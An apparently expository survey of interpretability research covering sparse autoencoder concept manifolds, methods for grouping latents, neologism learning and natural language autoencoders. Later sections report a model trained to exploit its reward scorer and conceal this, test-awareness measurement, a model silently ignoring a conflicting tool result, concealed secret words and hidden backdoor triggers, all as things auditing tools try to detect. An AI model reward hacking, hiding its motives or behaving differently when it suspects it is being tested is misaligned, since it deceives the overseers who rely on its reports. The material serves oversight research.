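Some groups of latents represent several objects rather than one. For example, latitude and longitude can vary independently, so they can have separate names. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or never occur together. The circle is irreducible because its coordinates constrain each other. If the first is −0.22, the second must be 0.97 or −0.97.

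### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs divide such shapes. (Bhalla also led the work on Temporal SAEs.) They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each shape that is present:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

For "a freezing Wednesday", m₁ might be a point on the weekday circle and m₂ a point on a temperature curve. If every shape is a straight ray, the model reduces to the usual picture of concepts as directions. The researchers don't claim that real networks fit the model exactly.

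An SAE can represent a shape in three ways:

| Regime | Latents used for the weekday circle | Active on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small fixed group that spans the circle's plane | The same group as on every other day, at different strengths |
| Shattering, or clean tiling | One latent per day | Only the Wednesday latent |
| Dilution | Many overlapping, partly redundant latents | Several latents, some of which are also active on Tuesday or Thursday |

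Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible if k latents span the shape and the cosine between any two decoder directions in the dictionary has an absolute value below 1/(2k − 1). An ideal encoder that reconstructs the shape well will then rely almost entirely on those k latents. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. Latents for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, so a dictionary that already tiles the circle doesn't meet the condition. The proof also doesn't cover an SAE's own encoder, which is simpler than the ideal one.

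### How SAEs divided known shapes

To see which regime occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues first built data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and line segments. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes, placed in 128 dimensions. They trained SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. For each shape, they then measured how well the few best latents could rebuild its contribution.

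Capture was best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents, and when more were active, several latents duplicated each other. Even with four, capture was probably only partial, because four of these shapes together span about ten dimensions on average, more than four latents can cover.

The researchers then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined shapes for days, years, colours, temperatures and other concepts. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a shape well after their number exceeded the shape's dimensions, so the SAEs were in the dilution regime. Many of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A label such as "years ending in 7" would be accurate for one of these latents, but identifying 1987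 requires the group.

### Recovering a group from what is active together

If an SAE has split a shape, researchers need a way to find the pieces. Similar decoder directions are an unreliable guide. In the weekday example, two latents along perpendicular axes have a cosine of 0, and the latents for Monday and Thursday have a cosine of −0.90, although each pair belongs to one circle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use patterns of activity:

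1. For each token, record every latent as active (+1) or inactive (−1).
2. Fit a model that gives each latent a number for how often it is active, and each pair a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, after taking all the other latents into account.
3. Ignore the signs of the couplings and let an algorithm find sets of latents with strong couplings among themselves.
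4. Check whether the values of each set vary along only a few dimensions, as they should if the set covers one shape.

The model in the second step is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. With s for the recorded values, h for the numbers that reflect frequency and J for the couplings, it is

p(s) ∝ exp(sum of J_ij s_i s_j over all pairs + sum of h_i s_i)

With only two latents, the coupling is

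J = ¼ ln( (tokens with both × tokens with neither) / (tokens with only the first × tokens with only the second) )

Suppose each latent is active on 100 of 1,000 tokens. If they are unrelated, they should coincide on about 10:

| Tokens where both are active | Coupling |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.63 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.71 |

A strong coupling between two latents, whether positive or negative, suggests that they belong in the same group. Latents that capture a shape are active together, while those that tile it exclude each other, as the latents for "Monday" and "Thursday" do. Controlling for the other latents removes couplings that exist only because a third latent tends to be active with both.

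On the synthetic data, the recovered groups matched the true shapes. In Llama, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that nobody had been looking for, related to imprecision and measurement error in scientific text. These are selected examples, so they don't show what share of the recovered groups is meaningful.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the couplings with four other measures of similarity, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Couplings separated the three sets clearly, but so did a simpler measure of how often one latent is active when another is. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation did not, but nine latents are too few to rule them out, and both have worked elsewhere. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the weekday circle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*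 (2026) used correlations between active latents in a driving model and found four groups of 27 to 64 latents. The groups reflected the intended route and the speed, although neither was used to form them.

The main weakness is that groups are hardest to recover under dilution, the regime that real SAEs appear to be in. Capture gives mostly positive couplings and shattering gives mostly negative ones, so each produces a distinct group. Dilution gives a mixture of both, and latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups further. Bhalla and colleagues call finding groups after training a workaround.

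Researchers can also group latents by their labels. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 latents by the similarity of their written descriptions. This is convenient for browsing, but it carries over any mistakes in the labels and can't show that latents work together.

The alternative is to learn groups during training. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) divide the dictionary into blocks of latents and limit how many blocks are active, but let the values inside an active block vary freely. On synthetic shapes, single blocks explained 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. Earlier researchers had found separate neurons for curves at different angles in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One block covered every angle, so "curve at 30 degrees" became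 a position within "curve orientation". The real networks in these experiments all process or generate images, so it is still unclear how well blocks suit language models.

### Does this explain known troubles with SAEs?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved shapes account for three familiar problems:

| Problem | Proposed explanation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Latents change when researchers retrain an SAE | Many different tilings cover the same shape equally well | Partly demonstrated |
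| Steering with one latent is brittle | The push moves the activation off the shape | Mostly argued |
| Labels for single latents mislead | Each latent shows only a patch of the shape | Partly demonstrated |

To study instability, they compared different SAEs trained on the same layer. The decoder directions matched poorly, but the latents' values on the points of a given shape had a very similar arrangement, as the explanation predicts. However, some agreement was guaranteed, because any SAE that reconstructs a shape well has to preserve its arrangement. The comparison also doesn't show that the latents that fail to return are the ones that tile shapes. The evidence from retraining is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents share a subspace across runs, which fits the explanation. But Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours return more often, whereas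 the explanation implies that interchangeable tiles should return less often.

On the weekday circle, steering a Monday activation by adding the Wednesday direction gives (0.78, 0.97), which points exactly at Tuesday and lies 25% outside the circle. Adding it five times as strongly makes Wednesday the closest day in direction, but the point is then almost five times as far from the centre as any real day. Replacing the Monday latent with the Wednesday one gives the right point, so the problem is adding one latent without adjusting the others. Bhalla and colleagues showed that moving Llama's activations between the averages for neighbouring values changes its output smoothly. This supports steering along the shape, but it isn't a direct comparison with steering along single latents.

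The latents for years each cover only part of a concept. A stronger test of labels would have one language model label each latent separately and another label the whole group, then compare how well the two sets of labels predict activity on new text.

### Tiling and the size of the dictionary

Tiling could also leave some concepts without a latent to name. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that extra latents kept lowering the loss slightly by dividing the circle more finely. An SAE might therefore use its latents to tile common shapes instead of representing rare features.

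They treat training as a choice of how many latents, nᵢ, to give each feature i:

total loss = sum of pᵢ L(nᵢ)

Here pᵢ is how often the feature occurs, and L is the loss that remains on it. They assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

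N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the number of features learned grows as the number of latents to the power 0.7, so increasing the number of latents tenfold yields only about five times as many features. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

Whether this happens in practice is unclear. When the distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle, probably because a fixed threshold no longer separates the days. At double strength, Tuesday has a projection of 1.25 onto the Wednesday direction, while Wednesday at half strength has only 0.5, so a threshold that excludes the first also excludes the second. Real activations vary in strength, which Michaud and colleagues consider the best argument that the problem may not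 arise. They also found few latents with almost identical directions in Gemma SAEs, whereas extremely fine tiling would produce many. But the SAEs for Llama used more latents per shape than the shape's dimensions required, so moderate tiling may be common even if extremely fine tiling is not.

### Testing methods on concepts with several values

A good representation of "animals" should cover the whole concept, including birds and reptiles as well as mammals. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, tested this for ten methods on animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, in four language models. Each method first identifies a region of activation space for the concept. The researchers then draw random points from the region and blend each one into the model's activation while it answers an unrelated request:

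h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Here h is the original activation, s is the random point and α is the strength of the intervention. A language model judges whether the answers mention the concept, read fluently and follow the request, and the researchers also measure how varied the mentioned examples are. The final score combines all four on a scale from 0 to 2. These are the results for days in three of the models:

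| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Better of two single directions | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Several SAE latents | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Flat subspaces centred on the concept's average | 1.76–1.84 | 1.75–1.81 | 1.70–1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

Regions with several dimensions clearly did better than single directions, but the curve clearly beat the flat subspaces only in Gemma. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, most of the flat subspaces' advantage over single directions came from their centre. Sampling points in all directions around the concept's average scored 1.39 across all concepts there, compared with 1.54–1.59 for the flat subspaces and 1.04 for the better single direction. This sampling worked much less well in the other models, so the subspaces' directions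 mattered too.

The low scores for SAE latents are weak evidence against using them in groups. Appapogu and colleagues chose the latents that best detected each concept, without checking whether they formed a group, and centred the region on zero instead of the concept's average. They also allowed negative strengths, which latents never have. The measure of variety favours larger regions, which is appropriate for "days of the week" but irrelevant to someone who only wants the model to mention Wednesday.

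### Is the weekday circle continuous?

A curve drawn through seven points doesn't show that the model uses the space between them. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues write that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly out of hope. They apply it to curved structures that activations appear to lie on, and leave open whether these structures meet the mathematical definition and whether the word will last.

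Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the weekday circle directly, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 2, they moved the activation for a day around the circle in equal steps and measured the effect near the end of the network. The output hardly changed while the activation was near a day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect if the days were seven separate states.

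They then looked for something that the gaps might represent:

- **Time of day.** In sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", the hour moved the activation at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours.
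- **Uncertainty.** In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle.
- **Ordinary text.** In excerpts from web pages, the earlier words shifted all seven days together. Once the researchers subtracted that shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported that steering along the same kind of curve changes the output smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found this only when they steered close to the output, where later layers can do little to pull the activation back towards a single day.

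Weekdays are naturally separate, whereas a temperature curve might well be continuous. It is also uncertain how reliably low sensitivity identifies the states a model normally uses. For weekdays, though, the results make "Wednesday" a better name for a latent than it would be if latents just covered arbitrary patches of the circle, because a latent with that label can match a distinct state of the model. Naming the circle is still useful too, because it shows which days are neighbours.

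### When to name the group

Single directions have advantages over groups. A direction gives researchers one number to read and one vector to add, and many latents reappear when an SAE is retrained. Appapogu and colleagues note that one direction is often enough to steer a yes/no concept such as refusal. Groups are also harder to describe consistently, because the axes inside them are arbitrary. Two people describing the same circle of days of the week could place different days at zero degrees.

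A group name is useful when a concept has several values, different latents respond to different values, and the relations between the values matter. Naming a group means predicting that at least one member is active whenever the concept is present, and that the pattern of activity identifies the value. Fel and colleagues similarly use a block's overall strength to determine whether a concept is present, and then the position within the block to identify its value.

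If an SAE had one latent for each day, an entry for the group could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Group name | Day of the week |
| Members | Seven latents, labelled "Monday" to "Sunday" |
| Relation between members | Usually one active at a time; neighbouring days have similar directions |
| Meaning of a position | Which day it is; no known meaning between days |
| Evidence for the group | Strong negative couplings, and values that vary along two main dimensions |
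| Scope | One SAE, one layer, English text |

Ablation can test whether the list of members is complete. Removing the "Wednesday" latent should mainly affect Wednesday, while removing all seven should leave the model unable to distinguish the days. If it still can, the group is missing some latents, or the model also represents the day somewhere else.

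## Naming what has no ready-made word

Some features of a language model can be named with existing words, such as "Wednesday" or "French". But a model may also represent things that people have never needed a word for, and naming these with the nearest familiar word can mislead. Some researchers therefore coin new words. Others drop the fixed list of names and have a language model describe each activation in a few sentences as it occurs.

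### The case against familiar words

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) uses this example to argue against familiar labels. Researchers want to find human concepts in networks, and a name like "sentiment" suggests that they have. The paper suggests writing "sentiment_M" instead, with M for machine, as a reminder that the network's concept only overlaps with the human one and probably differs from it in ways nobody has yet worked out.

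Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also argue that new words are practical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". The three researchers accept that a longer description in existing words may always be able to express a new concept, but think such descriptions would be too cumbersome to combine and reuse.

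The argument about bias is a stronger reason for caution than for coining words. "Sentiment_M" still makes most readers think of sentiment, and they would learn nothing from a completely unfamiliar word. With either name, someone still has to find texts where the neuron's activation doesn't match human judgements of sentiment.

### Teaching a model a new word

Neologism learning gives a coined word a meaning that a model can use. Researchers add one new token to a language model's vocabulary and copy its initial embedding (the vector that represents it in the model's input) from an unrelated word. They then train only this embedding, on questions that end with a request such as "Give me a ~short answer", where "~short" is the new token. Each question comes with a preferred reply that shows the concept and a rejected reply that doesn't. The rest of the model is frozen, so it behaves exactly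 as before when the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

A word trained this way can also stand for one of the model's own standards. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good, Gemma refused, which is consistent with the low scores it gives refusals.

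Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more fully on Gemma 3 4B. They measured how far a word moved the model from its ordinary behaviour towards the training examples:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

They also asked Gemma what each new word meant. In what they call plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation and measured the gap again. They tried single-word synonyms and also longer descriptions, which Gemini 2.5 Flash compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions:

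| Concept | New word | Longer description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The words worked well for every concept except long answers, and most of the longer descriptions worked about as well as the words. This is surprising because training included no descriptions of what the words meant. But Gemini could have inferred some concepts from how Gemma answered rather than from what Gemma wrote about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often in its answers.

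The synonyms are less reliable. For the word that meant short answers, Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the word that meant frequent use of "like", it gave "solitary", "lone" and "single". The researchers had copied the initial embeddings from "accurate" and "single", so these synonyms probably reflect where training started rather than what the words came to mean. Training the same word from several starting points would show which synonyms persist.

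Some synonyms affect a model in ways people wouldn't expect. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual replies and those examples.

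### Does a coined word keep its meaning?

An embedding works only in the model it was trained for. Another team could use the same training examples to teach its own model the word, but would have to check that the two versions behave alike. Ordinary words found through the process can sometimes be reused directly in other models. For example, "lack" also shortened the replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Gemini and the model in which the synonym was found both come from Google, so this is weak evidence that language models in general share such synonyms.

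A word's effect can also depend on the other words in the prompt, even within one model. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained two words on Mistral 7B, "~short" for brief answers and "~kidmode" for answers suited to young children. "~kidmode" closed 69% of the gap when used alone, but only 23% when the prompt also contained "~short". Negating the word had a sensible effect, since "not ~kidmode" gave more technical answers and "anti-~kidmode" gave even more technical ones. When asked what the word meant, the model sometimes produced made-up words, such as "poornessily".

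Hewitt and colleagues had better results when they trained three words together, including on examples that combined them. The words meant short answers, answers with more numbers, and answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability. The last is hard to describe in ordinary words that a model can follow. Gemma met that goal 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when the prompt gave five examples instead. A new word helps less with concepts that people can easily describe. Plain written instructions did as well as "~short" in Mistral and better than "~kidmode", closing 86% of the gap.

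A coined word is more useful than a latent's index number in some ways. It comes with examples that define it, and people can combine it with other words and test its effect. Nobody can use the index number in a prompt, and it loses its meaning when someone retrains the SAE.

But "~short" names a behaviour that the researchers demonstrated, not a feature they found inside the model. It could produce brief answers by activating any of several features. To coin a word for a particular latent, researchers could amplify it, train the word on the resulting text, and check whether the word then activates that latent and few others.

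### Describing each activation as it occurs

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, do without a fixed list of names. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, and Slava Chalnev developed a similar method independently. An NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does, but it uses English text where an SAE uses latents:

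1. The researchers record an activation h from one layer of the model they want to study.
2. A copy of that model, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description of four or five short passages.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one where h came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original text, and produces an estimate ĥ.
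4. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the descriptions, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to good estimates.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they ask to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. During later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned from the summaries.

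The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means it is perfect. For three Claude models, FVE rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the initial training to 0.6–0.8 at the end.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The researchers tested the descriptions on information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. Scores improved during training, though sometimes only slightly, as when accuracy on one classification task rose from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only a little, so the two copies had probably not developed a hidden code.

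Editing a description can also change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers replaced references to rabbits with references to mice, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and steered the model with the difference between them. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

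The most practical test involved a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that AI auditors with NLAs found this motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Without NLAs, they succeeded less than 3% of the time. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. Success was still rare and depended on the layer, as NLAs from a later layer mentioned some of the habits but not the motive.

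Many claims in the descriptions are false. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% about details. One description of a passage about Korean history mentioned a historical record that wasn't named in the passage. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming any conclusion with another method.

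*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B, shows that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee plausible claims. The researchers trained one NLA normally and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. Another language model judged 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims plausible and 0.7% of the other's. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's figure from 21%.

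This is partly because even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and the last word matters most for reconstruction. Training also removed useless material. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

Changing the training reward may prevent some false claims. *Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* reports an experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B in which an extra reward for names that appear in the text reduced invented names without losing the information needed for reconstruction. That reward can check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model is doing with it.

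### Why reconstruction doesn't establish truth

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the objective itself is the problem, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what it does. Their example is a description that first mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the objective does not penalize a false second part.

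Suppose the activation is (0.8, 0.6). The reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.5) from the description about softening bad news, and (0.8, 0.7) from a version in which the model is guessing the reader's social class. The squared error is 0.01 in both cases, so training does not favor the true description.

Chalnev's results in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) fit this argument. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better.

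Deleting true claims from an NLA's description hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so truth has some effect on the score. However, the trend is noisy, and the researchers tested only claims about the text. The rabbit experiment is stronger evidence for NLAs because it used steering to check a claim about the model's plans against what the model wrote, but this check was separate from the reconstruction score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) examines another safeguard, which is to score descriptions with a reconstructor that was not trained alongside the verbalizer. This can expose private conventions between the verbalizer and its original reconstructor, but a false clause that happens to point to the right region of activation space could still score well.

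### One-off states and the loss of a lasting name

NLAs suit states that form in one conversation and may never recur. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated the answer to a sum as 491, but a tool rigged by researchers returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was relying on its earlier calculation, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. An SAE could represent the state only as a combination of general latents, such as one for numbers ending in 91, and someone would have to interpret the combination.

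Free-text descriptions also help when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model switched languages. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in their original language.

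An NLA reads only one activation at a time, from one layer. Structure that lies in the relations between activations, such as the grid that Llama formed from a random walk, may not appear in any single description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs cannot currently reveal this kind of geometry.

The main drawback is that descriptions are hard to count. The verbalizer generates text by random sampling, so its description of the same activation can differ each time. To measure how often Claude suspected that it was being tested, the researchers had to return to a fixed category. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and another language model judged whether each description referred to an evaluation. A transcript counted as "aware" if at least one description did. This criterion was met on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1%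 of ordinary conversations.

The totals depend on how many descriptions the judge reads from each transcript. If it wrongly flags one description in 1,000, it will mark about 5% of transcripts by mistake when it reads 50 descriptions from each, and about 18% when it reads 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

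Comparison and lookup are also harder with an NLA. With an SAE, someone can search millions of stored texts for every token where one latent was active. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it too slow for large collections, and a text search of its descriptions will miss those that express the same idea in other words.

Two newer approaches recover part of what is lost. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) describe how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the original model's. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models they had fine-tuned to conceal one. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores candidate phrases against an activation instead of writing free text. Researchers can compare the scores if they use the same candidates throughout,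 but they won't detect anything missing from the list.

Descriptions are therefore most useful for finding a pattern. If the pattern recurs, researchers can train a probe for it or find a matching latent, give that a name, and test the name on new text. For a state that occurs once, the description and the evidence for it may be all that is worth recording.

### What makes a state represent one thing and not another

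Whether a label, a coined word or a description is correct depends on what the internal state represents. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle (here, a direction or pattern of activity) from its content (what it represents). Williams and colleagues note that philosophers disagree about what determines content. It could be the inputs that produce the state, the behaviour it leads to, or a match between the structure of the states and the structure of what they represent.

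These theories can lead to different names for the same feature. The latent that was active on business competition and promoted words about war is about business if judged by its inputs and about war if judged by its effects. The weekday circle fits the structural view because its points are in the same order as the days. There may be no single correct name until someone decides which relation matters for their purpose.

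Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, summarise three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that combine inputs and effects. A pattern of activity represents a property if:

- it carries information about the property, so a probe can detect it
- the model uses that information, so removing it makes the model worse at its task
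- it can misrepresent, so inserting the pattern where the property is absent makes the model act as if it were present

The third condition matters because a representation can be wrong. Claude's state was apparently mistaken about a user, which would be impossible if the state by definition always matched whether the user was a Russian speaker.

Neologism learning and NLAs only partly test the words and descriptions they produce. Neologism learning uses plug-in evaluation to test whether a word affects behaviour, and NLAs use reconstruction to test whether a description carries information about an activation.

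Descriptions also make stronger claims than most labels. "Russian" names a property, while "the user is a Russian speaker" is a claim that can be true or false. "The model believes that the user is a Russian speaker" adds an attitude towards that claim, which the model might instead doubt or merely consider. Williams and colleagues think that whether models make such distinctions internally is an important and little-studied question.

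In the experiments on test awareness, steering Claude towards or away from awareness changed the descriptions as expected, and so did making the test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But a state that tracked only how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, so these experiments don't establish that Claude believes it is being tested. A better test would use artificial-looking prompts from real users and realistic prompts from tests, each containing clear evidence of whether it is a test.

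### Concepts that may not translate

Some of a model's concepts may have no human equivalent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien concepts" for those that matter to a model's behaviour but that nobody could translate into terms people understand. They argue that interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are few or unimportant. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand most (in its weak form) or all (in its strong form) of what is important in the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They don't argue that the conjecture is true, and they leave the class of systems to be defined later.

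The best evidence that people can learn concepts new even to experts comes from chess. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe how researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. But the researchers specifically looked for teachable concepts, so their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

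Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people. They also point to tiny changes in a prompt that alter a model's answer for no apparent reason. Such cases show that people don't yet understand something, but no number of failed explanations can prove that a concept is untranslatable, because the next attempt might work.

NLAs don't settle the matter either. They leave 20–40% of the variance in activations unexplained, but some of that may be noise, or detail that doesn't fit in a short description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that models hold information they can't put into words. For example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to report the trigger. But the trigger could be an ordinary phrase, so a model may be unable to express something that any person would understand. Similarly, the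 word "lack" has a strange effect, but the concept behind it is brevity, which isn't alien to people.

If alien concepts exist, a coined word could refer to them before anyone can explain them. Šekrst and Geld recall the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that people once used a metal bar in Paris to fix what "one metre" referred to, without explaining what a metre is. The examples used to train a new word can fix its reference in the same way. Researchers could then use the word in prompts and record when it applies. An NLA has to describe the same state in words its verbalizer already has, so it may fluently describe the nearest human concept instead.
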